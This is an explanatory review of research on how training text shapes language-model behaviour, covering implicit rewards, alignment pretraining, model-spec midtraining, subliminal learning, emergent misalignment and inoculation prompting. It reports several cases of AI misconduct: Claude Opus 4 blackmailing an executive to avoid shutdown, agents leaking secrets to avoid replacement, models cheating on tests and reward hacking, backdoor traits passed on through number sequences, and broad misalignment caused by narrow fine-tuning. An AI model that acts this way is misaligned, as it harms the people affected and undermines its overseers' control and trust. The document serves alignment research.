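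Li and colleagues prove that the reward ranks answers nearly as the true reward would, provided that the model closely predicts an expert whose more frequent answers really are better. That assumption is reasonable for carefully chosen demonstrations, but not for a health forum. They also prove an upper limit on the shortfall that remains after reinforcement learning on this reward. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas the limit for plain imitation grows with the square of the length. But training that only maximises this reward makes the model write its single most probable answer every time, which would remove the errors of a 30% minority but make those of a 60% majority permanent. Li and colleagues recognise that the method could amplify a model's biases, and suggest correcting it occasionally with human feedback or fixed rules.

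On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, a method based on a language model's next-word probabilities averaged 70.2%, about the same as the best separately trained reward model compared, at 70.1%. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but only slightly better than chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). The probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained further after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about what a model learns from documents alone.

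Changing the prompt changed which answers the method favored. On a set of answers written for different fields, it picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time when the prompt described an academic setting and 30% of the time when the prompt described entertainment. It picked the preferred entertainment answer 53% of the time with the academic prompt and 72% with the entertainment prompt. This supports the claim that a prompt can make a model apply different standards, at least if the model has learned to follow instructions.

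In the reinforcement learning experiment, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they describe as a base model. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they print, the original model's answer drifted into nonsense and Python code, so part of the gain may come from staying on the subject.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a less favourable result for plain prediction. They trained models on demonstrations with the ordinary loss plus a term that ties the probability of each token to the change in the estimated value of the text:

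$$-\log p_t+\lambda\left(\log p_t+V_t-\gamma V_{t+1}\right)^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the extra term, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With λ at zero, only next-token prediction remains. They then extracted rewards for texts the models had written, and measured how well these rewards agreed with the usual measures of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 no relation:

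| Task and measure | With the extra term | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The model with the extra term also had the advantage of training partly on its own outputs. These made up about a tenth of its training examples, and the method contrasted them with the demonstrations, which Wulfmeier and colleagues say was important for consistent correlations. Training on prediction alone included no such contrast. The resulting rewards were useless for ranking a model's own answers, although Li and colleagues found a similar reward helpful for ranking answers in a benchmark.

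### Judgements in the hidden states

A language model's probabilities may be a poor place to look for what it has learned about what people want. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models built from the same language model and trained on the same preference pairs. The implicit model's reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The explicit model's reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the answer.

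In a controlled experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both reward models, explicit and implicit, learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one ranked 2% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Accuracy on paraphrases can fall below chance because of the softmax. Suppose "I agree" is the preferred answer. Training raises the probability of its words and lowers the probability of other words that could take their place, including those of "Definitely". Lowering the probability of "I disagree" likewise raises the probability of other ways of disagreeing. The reward for a paraphrase can therefore move in the wrong direction. An explicit reward model gives two paraphrases similar rewards because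 their hidden states tend to be similar.

The result doesn't directly refute Li and colleagues, because Razin and colleagues studied how rewards change under training on preferences, while Li and colleagues used the probabilities unchanged. The implicit models also matched or beat the explicit ones when the test moved to a different subject, such as from general chat to mathematics or code. But a reward based on the probability of exact words is clearly at risk of reflecting the wording as well as the meaning.

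Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can give a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one while being extremely unlikely to write the right answer itself. Starting from Pythia 1B, a small base model, they trained reward models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct route when it had to write one.

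Other researchers have read judgements from hidden states by making very small additions to the network. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a method that learns one weighted sum to score each token and another to set how much that token counts. The method outperformed ordinary reward models despite having less than 0.005% as many parameters. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of general language models could distinguish good answers from bad ones. Liang, Li and colleagues write in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* that hidden states can help check whether an answer is correct, while confidence based on token probabilities is often miscalibrated.

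Much of this work concerns correct answers rather than tactful or considerate ones, and many of the models had already trained on more than documents. The paraphrase experiment, however, includes base models. Razin and colleagues checked whether the direction in the hidden states that separated the original agreeing and disagreeing answers also separated their paraphrases. It did for about 97% of pairs in the base models and 100% in the models trained to follow instructions. Prediction had therefore taught the base models to represent agreement in a way that carried over to new wordings. Finding the direction still required examples marked as preferred or rejected, because nothing in the documents identifies agreement as the quality to reward.

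## Writing the wanted behaviour into the training documents

A base model can learn to represent agreement, tact or care with facts without any sign in its training that people want these qualities from it. Developers can supply that sign by changing only the training text and keeping the same next-token prediction loss. They can mark the good parts of existing text, choose which documents to use, or write new documents that describe the behaviour they want.

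### Marking text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a method they call conditional training, which marks the training text as good or bad. They trained models with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer first rated every sentence or line. The scorer was a classifier for insults and threats in one experiment, a detector for personal information such as email addresses in another, and a program that checks the formatting of Python code in a third. The researchers put a special "good" token before each sentence or line that scored well enough, and a "bad" token before the rest. The model learned to predict the marked text in the ordinary way. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" token.

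The token works like the reference to an official leaflet in a prompt, except that the developers decide how reliable it is. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{text})}{P(\text{good})}$$

Suppose that 30% of the answers to a question are wrong, and that the scorer marks 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones as good. After the "good" token, a calibrated model gives a wrong answer with probability

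$$\frac{0.3\times 0.1}{0.3\times 0.1+0.7\times 0.9}\approx 0.045$$

The errors that remain are the ones the scorer let through.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is offensive, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, which meant dropping the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Filtering came close to conditional training on the scores and beat it on code formatting. But on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method, judging by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model. Conditional training marks the bad text instead of removing it, so the model can still learn from it. However, models trained this way solved fewer programming problems than ordinary ones.

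The researchers also took ordinary models that were halfway or nine tenths of the way through training and introduced the marks only for the remainder. The score for personal information ended at 0.0013 with marks throughout, 0.0018 with marks in the second half and 0.0023 with marks in the last tenth. Marking from the start had an advantage because it supplied two to ten times as much marked text, and Korbak and colleagues themselves tie the result to the quantity of feedback. They left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because they couldn't get competitive results with it, so the experiment doesn't show that marking beats the method most developers went on to use.

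The same scorers marked the training text and graded the output, so the results also miss anything a scorer overlooks. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out offensive or private text, the scores kept rising through all ten rounds. Models trained with marks from the start were more resistant. On personal information, they took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with marks added only late in training reached after one.

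### Documents about how AI systems behave

Web text contains a lot about AI, from technical papers on deception to film plots in which a computer turns on its crew. A good predictor continues a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" the way texts about AI usually continue. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such texts affect a model's behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, and varied only what the text contained about AI.

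One model trained on unfiltered text. A second trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total. Two others trained on the unfiltered text with about 1% synthetic documents added. Language models wrote these documents for the purpose, as mock research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI system has an opportunity to misbehave. The system does what its developers would want in one model's documents but not in the other's.

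The test had 4,174 questions, each with two options. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The team calls the second kind of option misaligned. They had produced matching documents for 2,671 of the questions, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

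All the models then received the same further training on Olmo 3's demonstrations and preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after this training. The last two columns give results with an instruction describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. "Late" means that the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end of base training, and made up half of those tokens.

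| Training text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After further training, matching | After further training, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Documents about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned documents, late | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
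| Misaligned documents, late | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The aligned documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. After the further training, the rates were 9% with these documents and 34% without. Adding good examples helped more than filtering out bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their aligned documents often describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered model saw very little text about such situations.

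The model in the fifth row, which was trained on extra misaligned documents throughout, started out slightly worse than the ordinary one on the matching questions. But after the further training, it chose the misaligned option much less often, 21% of the time against 34%. This doesn't fit the simple idea that models become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to represent bad behaviour early is easier to train out of it. However, adding the same kind of documents late left the finished model worse than the ordinary one. The model in the fifth row had also begun to improve during midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned documents, and the team has no explanation for that. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

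### What the two-option questions can show

A model passes this test by giving the right letter. The options state what is at stake, and the misaligned ones often mention deception openly, so the test measures whether the model predicts that an AI assistant would pick the well-behaved option. It does not measure what the model would do during a long task where the opportunity to misbehave is not labelled. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their models are too weak for a more realistic test. The questions without matching documents are also less independent than they sound, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, from texts on the same subject.

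Two further results in the paper suggest that the resemblance between documents and questions matters. In one trial, the synthetic documents were long stories with a kindly AI character, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. These helped much less, though the difference could also be because much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. The team also tested some models from other developers on the same questions. OLMo 2 7B, an older relative of Olmo 3 whose training included none of these documents, chose the misaligned option 7.7% of the time after the same instruction, and 3.7% of the time on the second set. That is slightly better than the model trained on aligned documents, but without the instruction it did slightly worse on both sets. A larger amount of ordinary training can evidently produce similar scores.

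The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 for the ordinary model to 45 with aligned documents throughout training, or 47 when they were added late. Most of the drop came from a few tests. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the score fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. Misaligned documents lowered it to 54%, so the drop probably has little to do with the documents' moral content. It may come from diluting a carefully tuned mixture of text, or from chance.

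In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a much more capable model, the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model of 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

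The three models ranked in the expected order on the two-option questions, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. In chat tests, which included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on most measures. In tests where the model acts on its own, such as impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the three models' averages were statistically indistinguishable. The model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents on one benchmark about concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the third model on every chat test. The researchers suggest that training on any documents about the subject may have mattered more than how the AI systems in those documents behaved. They used only 340 million tokens, which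 they say may have been too few.

### Describing a character before demonstrating it

AI companies now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the new constitution moves away from a simple list of rules. Developers can show a model demonstrations of the behaviour such a text describes, but demonstrations don't specify the reasons for it. They can also train the model on documents that explain the text before showing it the demonstrations.

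*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference using preferences about cheese. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie might learn to prefer cheap things, American things, or just cream cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one that explained such preferences by affordability and one by American culture. They had a language model write documents about each specification, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred affordable art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

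They also tried the method on a serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it is about to lose its place to another system, and has an opportunity to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The training conversations were single questions with answers and contained nothing like it. Here are the percentages of harmful actions:

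| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the treatment | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

Documents alone and demonstrations alone both fell well short of the two combined. The combination also needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result as demonstrations alone. However, with up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions then scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

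The content of the specification mattered too. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, in 12% when the specification had many detailed subrules, and in 2% when it explained the reasons for each rule.

Anthropic trains Claude on documents of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems both improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like them. The company's impression is that teaching the underlying principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. This is a developer's account of its own product, but it is consistent with the results on the Qwen models.

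Anthropic also explains why such training was necessary. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 found evidence of an affair in the inbox of an executive who was about to shut it down, and used it to blackmail the executive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company traced this behaviour to science fiction in the training text. The OpenAI experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because in its blackmail scenario the model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI systems did no worse than the model trained without them.

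### Knowing a rule and following it

The technique behind these documents comes from research on changing a model's beliefs. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, have a language model write thousands of articles, reports and forum posts from that world, and train another model on them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the technique can implant beliefs, but models sometimes learn them badly, for instance when the documents say that something is not true.

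Knowledge of this kind doesn't always affect behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes an attempt to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. Early versions trained on documents about the traits could list them when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. For many weeks, the team got no positive results from midtraining, often because it damaged the model's other abilities. Documents eventually helped on most of the team's tests. The team thinks the improvement came from making the documents realistic and planning them carefully, but it didn't test each change separately.

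Some of their failures came from unintended patterns in the data. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is vague, they generated conversations in which it did so. Each conversation was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" If every example of a situation contains the same response, a model can lower its loss by learning the response and ignoring the situation. Anyone who reads enough of the data can see these patterns, unlike traits that pass from one model to another through text that never mentions them.

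Baines and colleagues made the most direct test of whether described principles govern behaviour. They invented a job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. Its motive could be to follow a charter that distributes work fairly and ignores price, or to hire the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers with one motive or the other, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice. They then tested it on new cases where the motives led to different choices. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which agrees with the cheese experiment.

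The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflict and the answer follows the other motive. The first model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and claimed a preference for rules over profit.

Fewer than 100,000 tokens of demonstrations can outweigh 190 million tokens of documents. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both motives equally well, so only these could distinguish between the motives, and they all favoured profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents make the charter 1,000 times as plausible as profit, and that each conflicting demonstration is twice as probable if the dispatcher wants profit. Ten of them bring the odds back to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024,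 and there were 164. A sensible learner might well conclude that the trainers wanted profit. Real training data is more likely to be inconsistent, but the motive from the documents still weakened when 10% of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both.

The results were more discouraging for rules that no demonstration covered. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, this time with every demonstration agreeing with the charter, and tested the other two, which appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting,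 the models learned an imaginary programming language, Python 4, from documents about all its rules and demonstrations of half of them. As training on the demonstrations continued, the models followed the other half less and less.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and companies may have better training methods. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also found that what a model learns from documents can fade. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that present concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 questions about animal welfare, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. After both were trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals, the first copy had lost its advantage.

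The initial comparison is also uneven. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training and the answers only 0.19 million, because the training loss did not include the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the language model that graded the test, had also written the documents and may have favoured their way of reasoning. The disappearance of the effect is harder to dismiss, although a company would use far more documents and far more later training. By contrast, when Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 729 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same.

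### The claim that prediction cannot be gamed

*The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training on documents is safer in principle than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a rater scores highly. If the rater overrates some kind of bad answer, the model is likely to find it by chance and then produce more of it, a failure known as reward hacking. Next-word prediction does not create this incentive. The loss is lowest when the model's output has the same distribution as its training text, so if 99% of the behaviour in the text is good and 1% is bad, the model should behave well about 99% of the time. An automatic labeller is also easier to build than a rater, because it only has to be right about the existing text, not about everything a clever model might produce. The post concludes that getting a model to pursue the intended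 goal comes down to choosing the right documents, and that the problem is therefore basically solved.

Some arithmetic shows how much there is to the argument. Suppose a rater accepts half of all ordinary answers, but always accepts one that flatters the reader in a certain way. Only one answer in 1,000 does so. Training once on the accepted answers raises the share of flattering ones to about two in 1,000. Now suppose that the model writes new answers, the rater selects from them, the model trains on the selection, and the cycle repeats. As in the parity experiment, each round doubles the odds:

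$$\frac{1}{999}\times 2^{10}\approx 1.03$$

After ten rounds, about half of all answers contain the flattery, even though every round consisted of next-token prediction on a fixed set of texts. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't protect against flattery by itself. The protection comes from using documents that don't depend on the model's own attempts to please the rater.

Developers are moving away from that condition. In Google DeepMind's work, a larger Gemini model wrote the examples, revised them, and filtered out poor ones. A single pass by another model leaves little room for exploitation. But the post also recommends finding the failures that remain after training, editing the documents and training again, so the test results guide training much as a rater's judgements would. Anthropic reported that training on material close to its test scenarios lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour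 in those scenarios, but not on separate held-out measures. The test had become less informative even though nobody had used the scenarios as a reward.

A model can also predict the training text perfectly without the text determining its motive. According to a caveat in a footnote to the post, a model might pursue a different goal from the one its documents illustrate, behaving identically in the situations they cover but differently elsewhere. In the trading experiment, the two models learned from the same demonstrations but made mostly opposite choices when the motives favoured different actions.

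Behaving well 99% of the time may not be enough. A model that makes 100 independent decisions, with a 1% chance of misbehaving in each, has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once. The post proposes having several models check each other. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, but copies trained on the same documents will tend to fail on the same decisions. A hostile user can also look for prompts that make the rare misbehaviour likely, as the search against Korbak and colleagues' models did.

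Training on documents is seldom the last stage, because developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and code, whether or not they think it is a good way to teach good behaviour. Baines and colleagues repeated their trading experiment with Gemma 4 26B, rewarding the model for correct assignments instead of showing it examples. They again used only cases where the charter and profit agreed. With demonstrations, charter documents had raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points compared with a model trained without them. With rewards and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from it, but still chose the cheapest crew, although the reward had never favoured profit over the charter.

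## Traits that pass through words that do not mention them

Developers can teach a model a behaviour with documents that describe it. Text can also change a model's behaviour without mentioning that behaviour, and in one line of experiments the text consists only of numbers.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A language model with some trait, the teacher, writes sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trains to predict them and takes on the trait.

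Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, stating that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with random numbers, and a program discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student was the same model without the instruction about cats, and they trained it on 10,000 of the remaining answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained "cat".

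The pushes the student gets from the teacher's random numbers don't quite cancel, as they would if the numbers were pure noise. Suppose that at some position the student gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.10, and the teacher, influenced by its instruction, writes it with probability 0.12. The average push on the 7 is then 0.02, always in the same direction. Such differences seem to matter at only a few positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect disappears if training leaves out the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions.

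The same paper gives a condition for the effect, which is that teacher and student share a base model. A short calculation for the simplest case shows why this matters. Suppose both start from the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters have since moved by a small amount Δ, which changes its score for token i by dᵢ. Its probabilities q now differ slightly from the student's probabilities p. When the student trains on the teacher's tokens, the average push on each score is qᵢ − pᵢ. The part of the student's movement that points in the direction of Δ is then proportional to

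$$\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,d_i\ \approx\ \sum_i p_i\,(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ, weighted by p. The right-hand side can't be negative, so one small step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the text is about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, Δ is the direction that strengthens the trait, and the student's step tends to strengthen it too. If the student started from different parameters, the same scores would depend on them in a different way and the guarantee would be lost.

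The calculation doesn't determine how large the effect will be or what happens after thousands of steps. By then the student may match the teacher's digits without having the trait.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. In this table, the trait is a love of wolves, and the figures are the percentages of answers from Qwen2.5 7B that mention them. Before training it was 8.9%. The system prompts simply tell the student that it is Qwen or ChatGPT:

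| Prompt in training | Prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, which has nothing to do with wolves. At rank 8, the student trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under the Qwen prompt. For students trained to like cats or eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and applying the correction everywhere except that word removed the effect. Gemma 3 showed subliminal learning, but Llama 3.1 did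 not.

Nief and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains models.

In these experiments the teacher has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its prompt, so the calculation above doesn't apply directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction about the animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's hidden states. When the researchers removed this vector while the teacher was writing, the numbers it wrote no longer passed on the trait. When they added the vector without giving any instruction, the numbers did pass it on. The student apparently learns to produce a similar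 vector by itself.

A single vector doesn't explain every case, though. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also pick up abilities from unrelated data. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best steering vector reached 48.8%, and no system prompt the researchers found matched the student. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after some trigger. Students trained on its numbers tried to hack a game 58% of the time.

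So predicting apparently arbitrary words can transmit what somebody wanted, since the teacher's instruction expressed a wish and the student ended up following it. But a person couldn't write a wish down in this way, because the information is in small differences between two sets of probabilities that belong to one particular network. A cat lover typing random numbers wouldn't reproduce any of those differences. Writing such a message requires a copy of the student's base model that already has the trait, or perhaps a program that selects suitable text; *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) mentions data selection as another route for hidden traits. For developers who train models on text from closely related models, the finding is mainly a warning that reading the text may not reveal everything it teaches.

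### Narrow bad answers with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, the training text has an obvious meaning, but the model learns something much broader from it. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that resembled a coding task.

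The original study had two control datasets, one of secure code and one of the same insecure code requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither seemed to cause broad misalignment. The model learned to write the same code in the second control as in the main experiment, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant appears malicious when it gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but not when the user asked for it. On this view, the fine-tuned model adopts the kind of character that would have written its training text, much as a base model infers an author from a prompt.

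Dubiński and colleagues, who include several of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on the second control's data and confirmed that almost none of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when they put the same questions inside a request for help with class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. In GPT-4o, the rate with this wording was only 0.3%.

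They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning has two effects, a general change in behaviour and a change tied to cues in the training text. This fits how the loss works, because a general change towards malice does not raise the loss if all the examples are insecure code. If the examples also include ordinary conversations, a general change makes those conversations harder to predict, so a change limited to code lowers the loss further.

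Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar directions associated with misalignment in the hidden states of separately fine-tuned models, and that could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's hidden states on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore bring out tendencies already present from earlier training.

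Emergent misalignment can arise even when the training text does not obviously suggest a malicious character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

The size and permanence of the effect also depend on incidental details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly switch the models between bad and good behaviour.

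### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a request for insecure code makes the code less harmful as training text, developers could add such requests on purpose. Two teams tried this in late 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, they added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and left the answers unchanged. After training, they used the model without that request.

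In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish.", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. They also found that adding one sentence, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

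The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested in their own *Inoculation Prompting* whether a model can learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that cheat by returning the one value a visible test expects. The model learned to cheat when trained without an added instruction. When the training prompts asked for programs that pass only the visible test, it wrote more correct programs and cheated less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was a cheat. They think it learned the format and syntax of the answers without the cheating.

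The method requires knowing in advance what to ask for, and small changes of wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much better at stopping a model from agreeing with wrong answers than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The method can also suppress traits that the trainer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, and inoculated it against playfulness. This also suppressed empathy, probably because playful answers tend to sound empathetic.

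### Does reduced surprise explain it?

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by the fact that a word the model already expects produces only a small gradient. If the added instruction already makes the bad answer likely, training on that answer should change the model's general behaviour less.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula for a whole answer y to a question x:

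$$A(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x,\text{instruction})-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The larger A is, the less training has to change. Suppose the bad answer is 1,000 times as common in the training data as in the model's own output. If the instruction makes the model 100 times as likely to write it, training has to supply only the remaining factor of 10.

If the explanation is right, an instruction should work better the more it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, Qwen 2 on the cheating programs, none of their instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet some worked well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait before training. These cases don't refute the explanation, because an instruction can make a bad answer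 thousands of times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. Counting bad answers is therefore a crude way to measure surprise.

In Tan and colleagues' tests with insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not. Merely adding a sentence therefore can't explain the effect.

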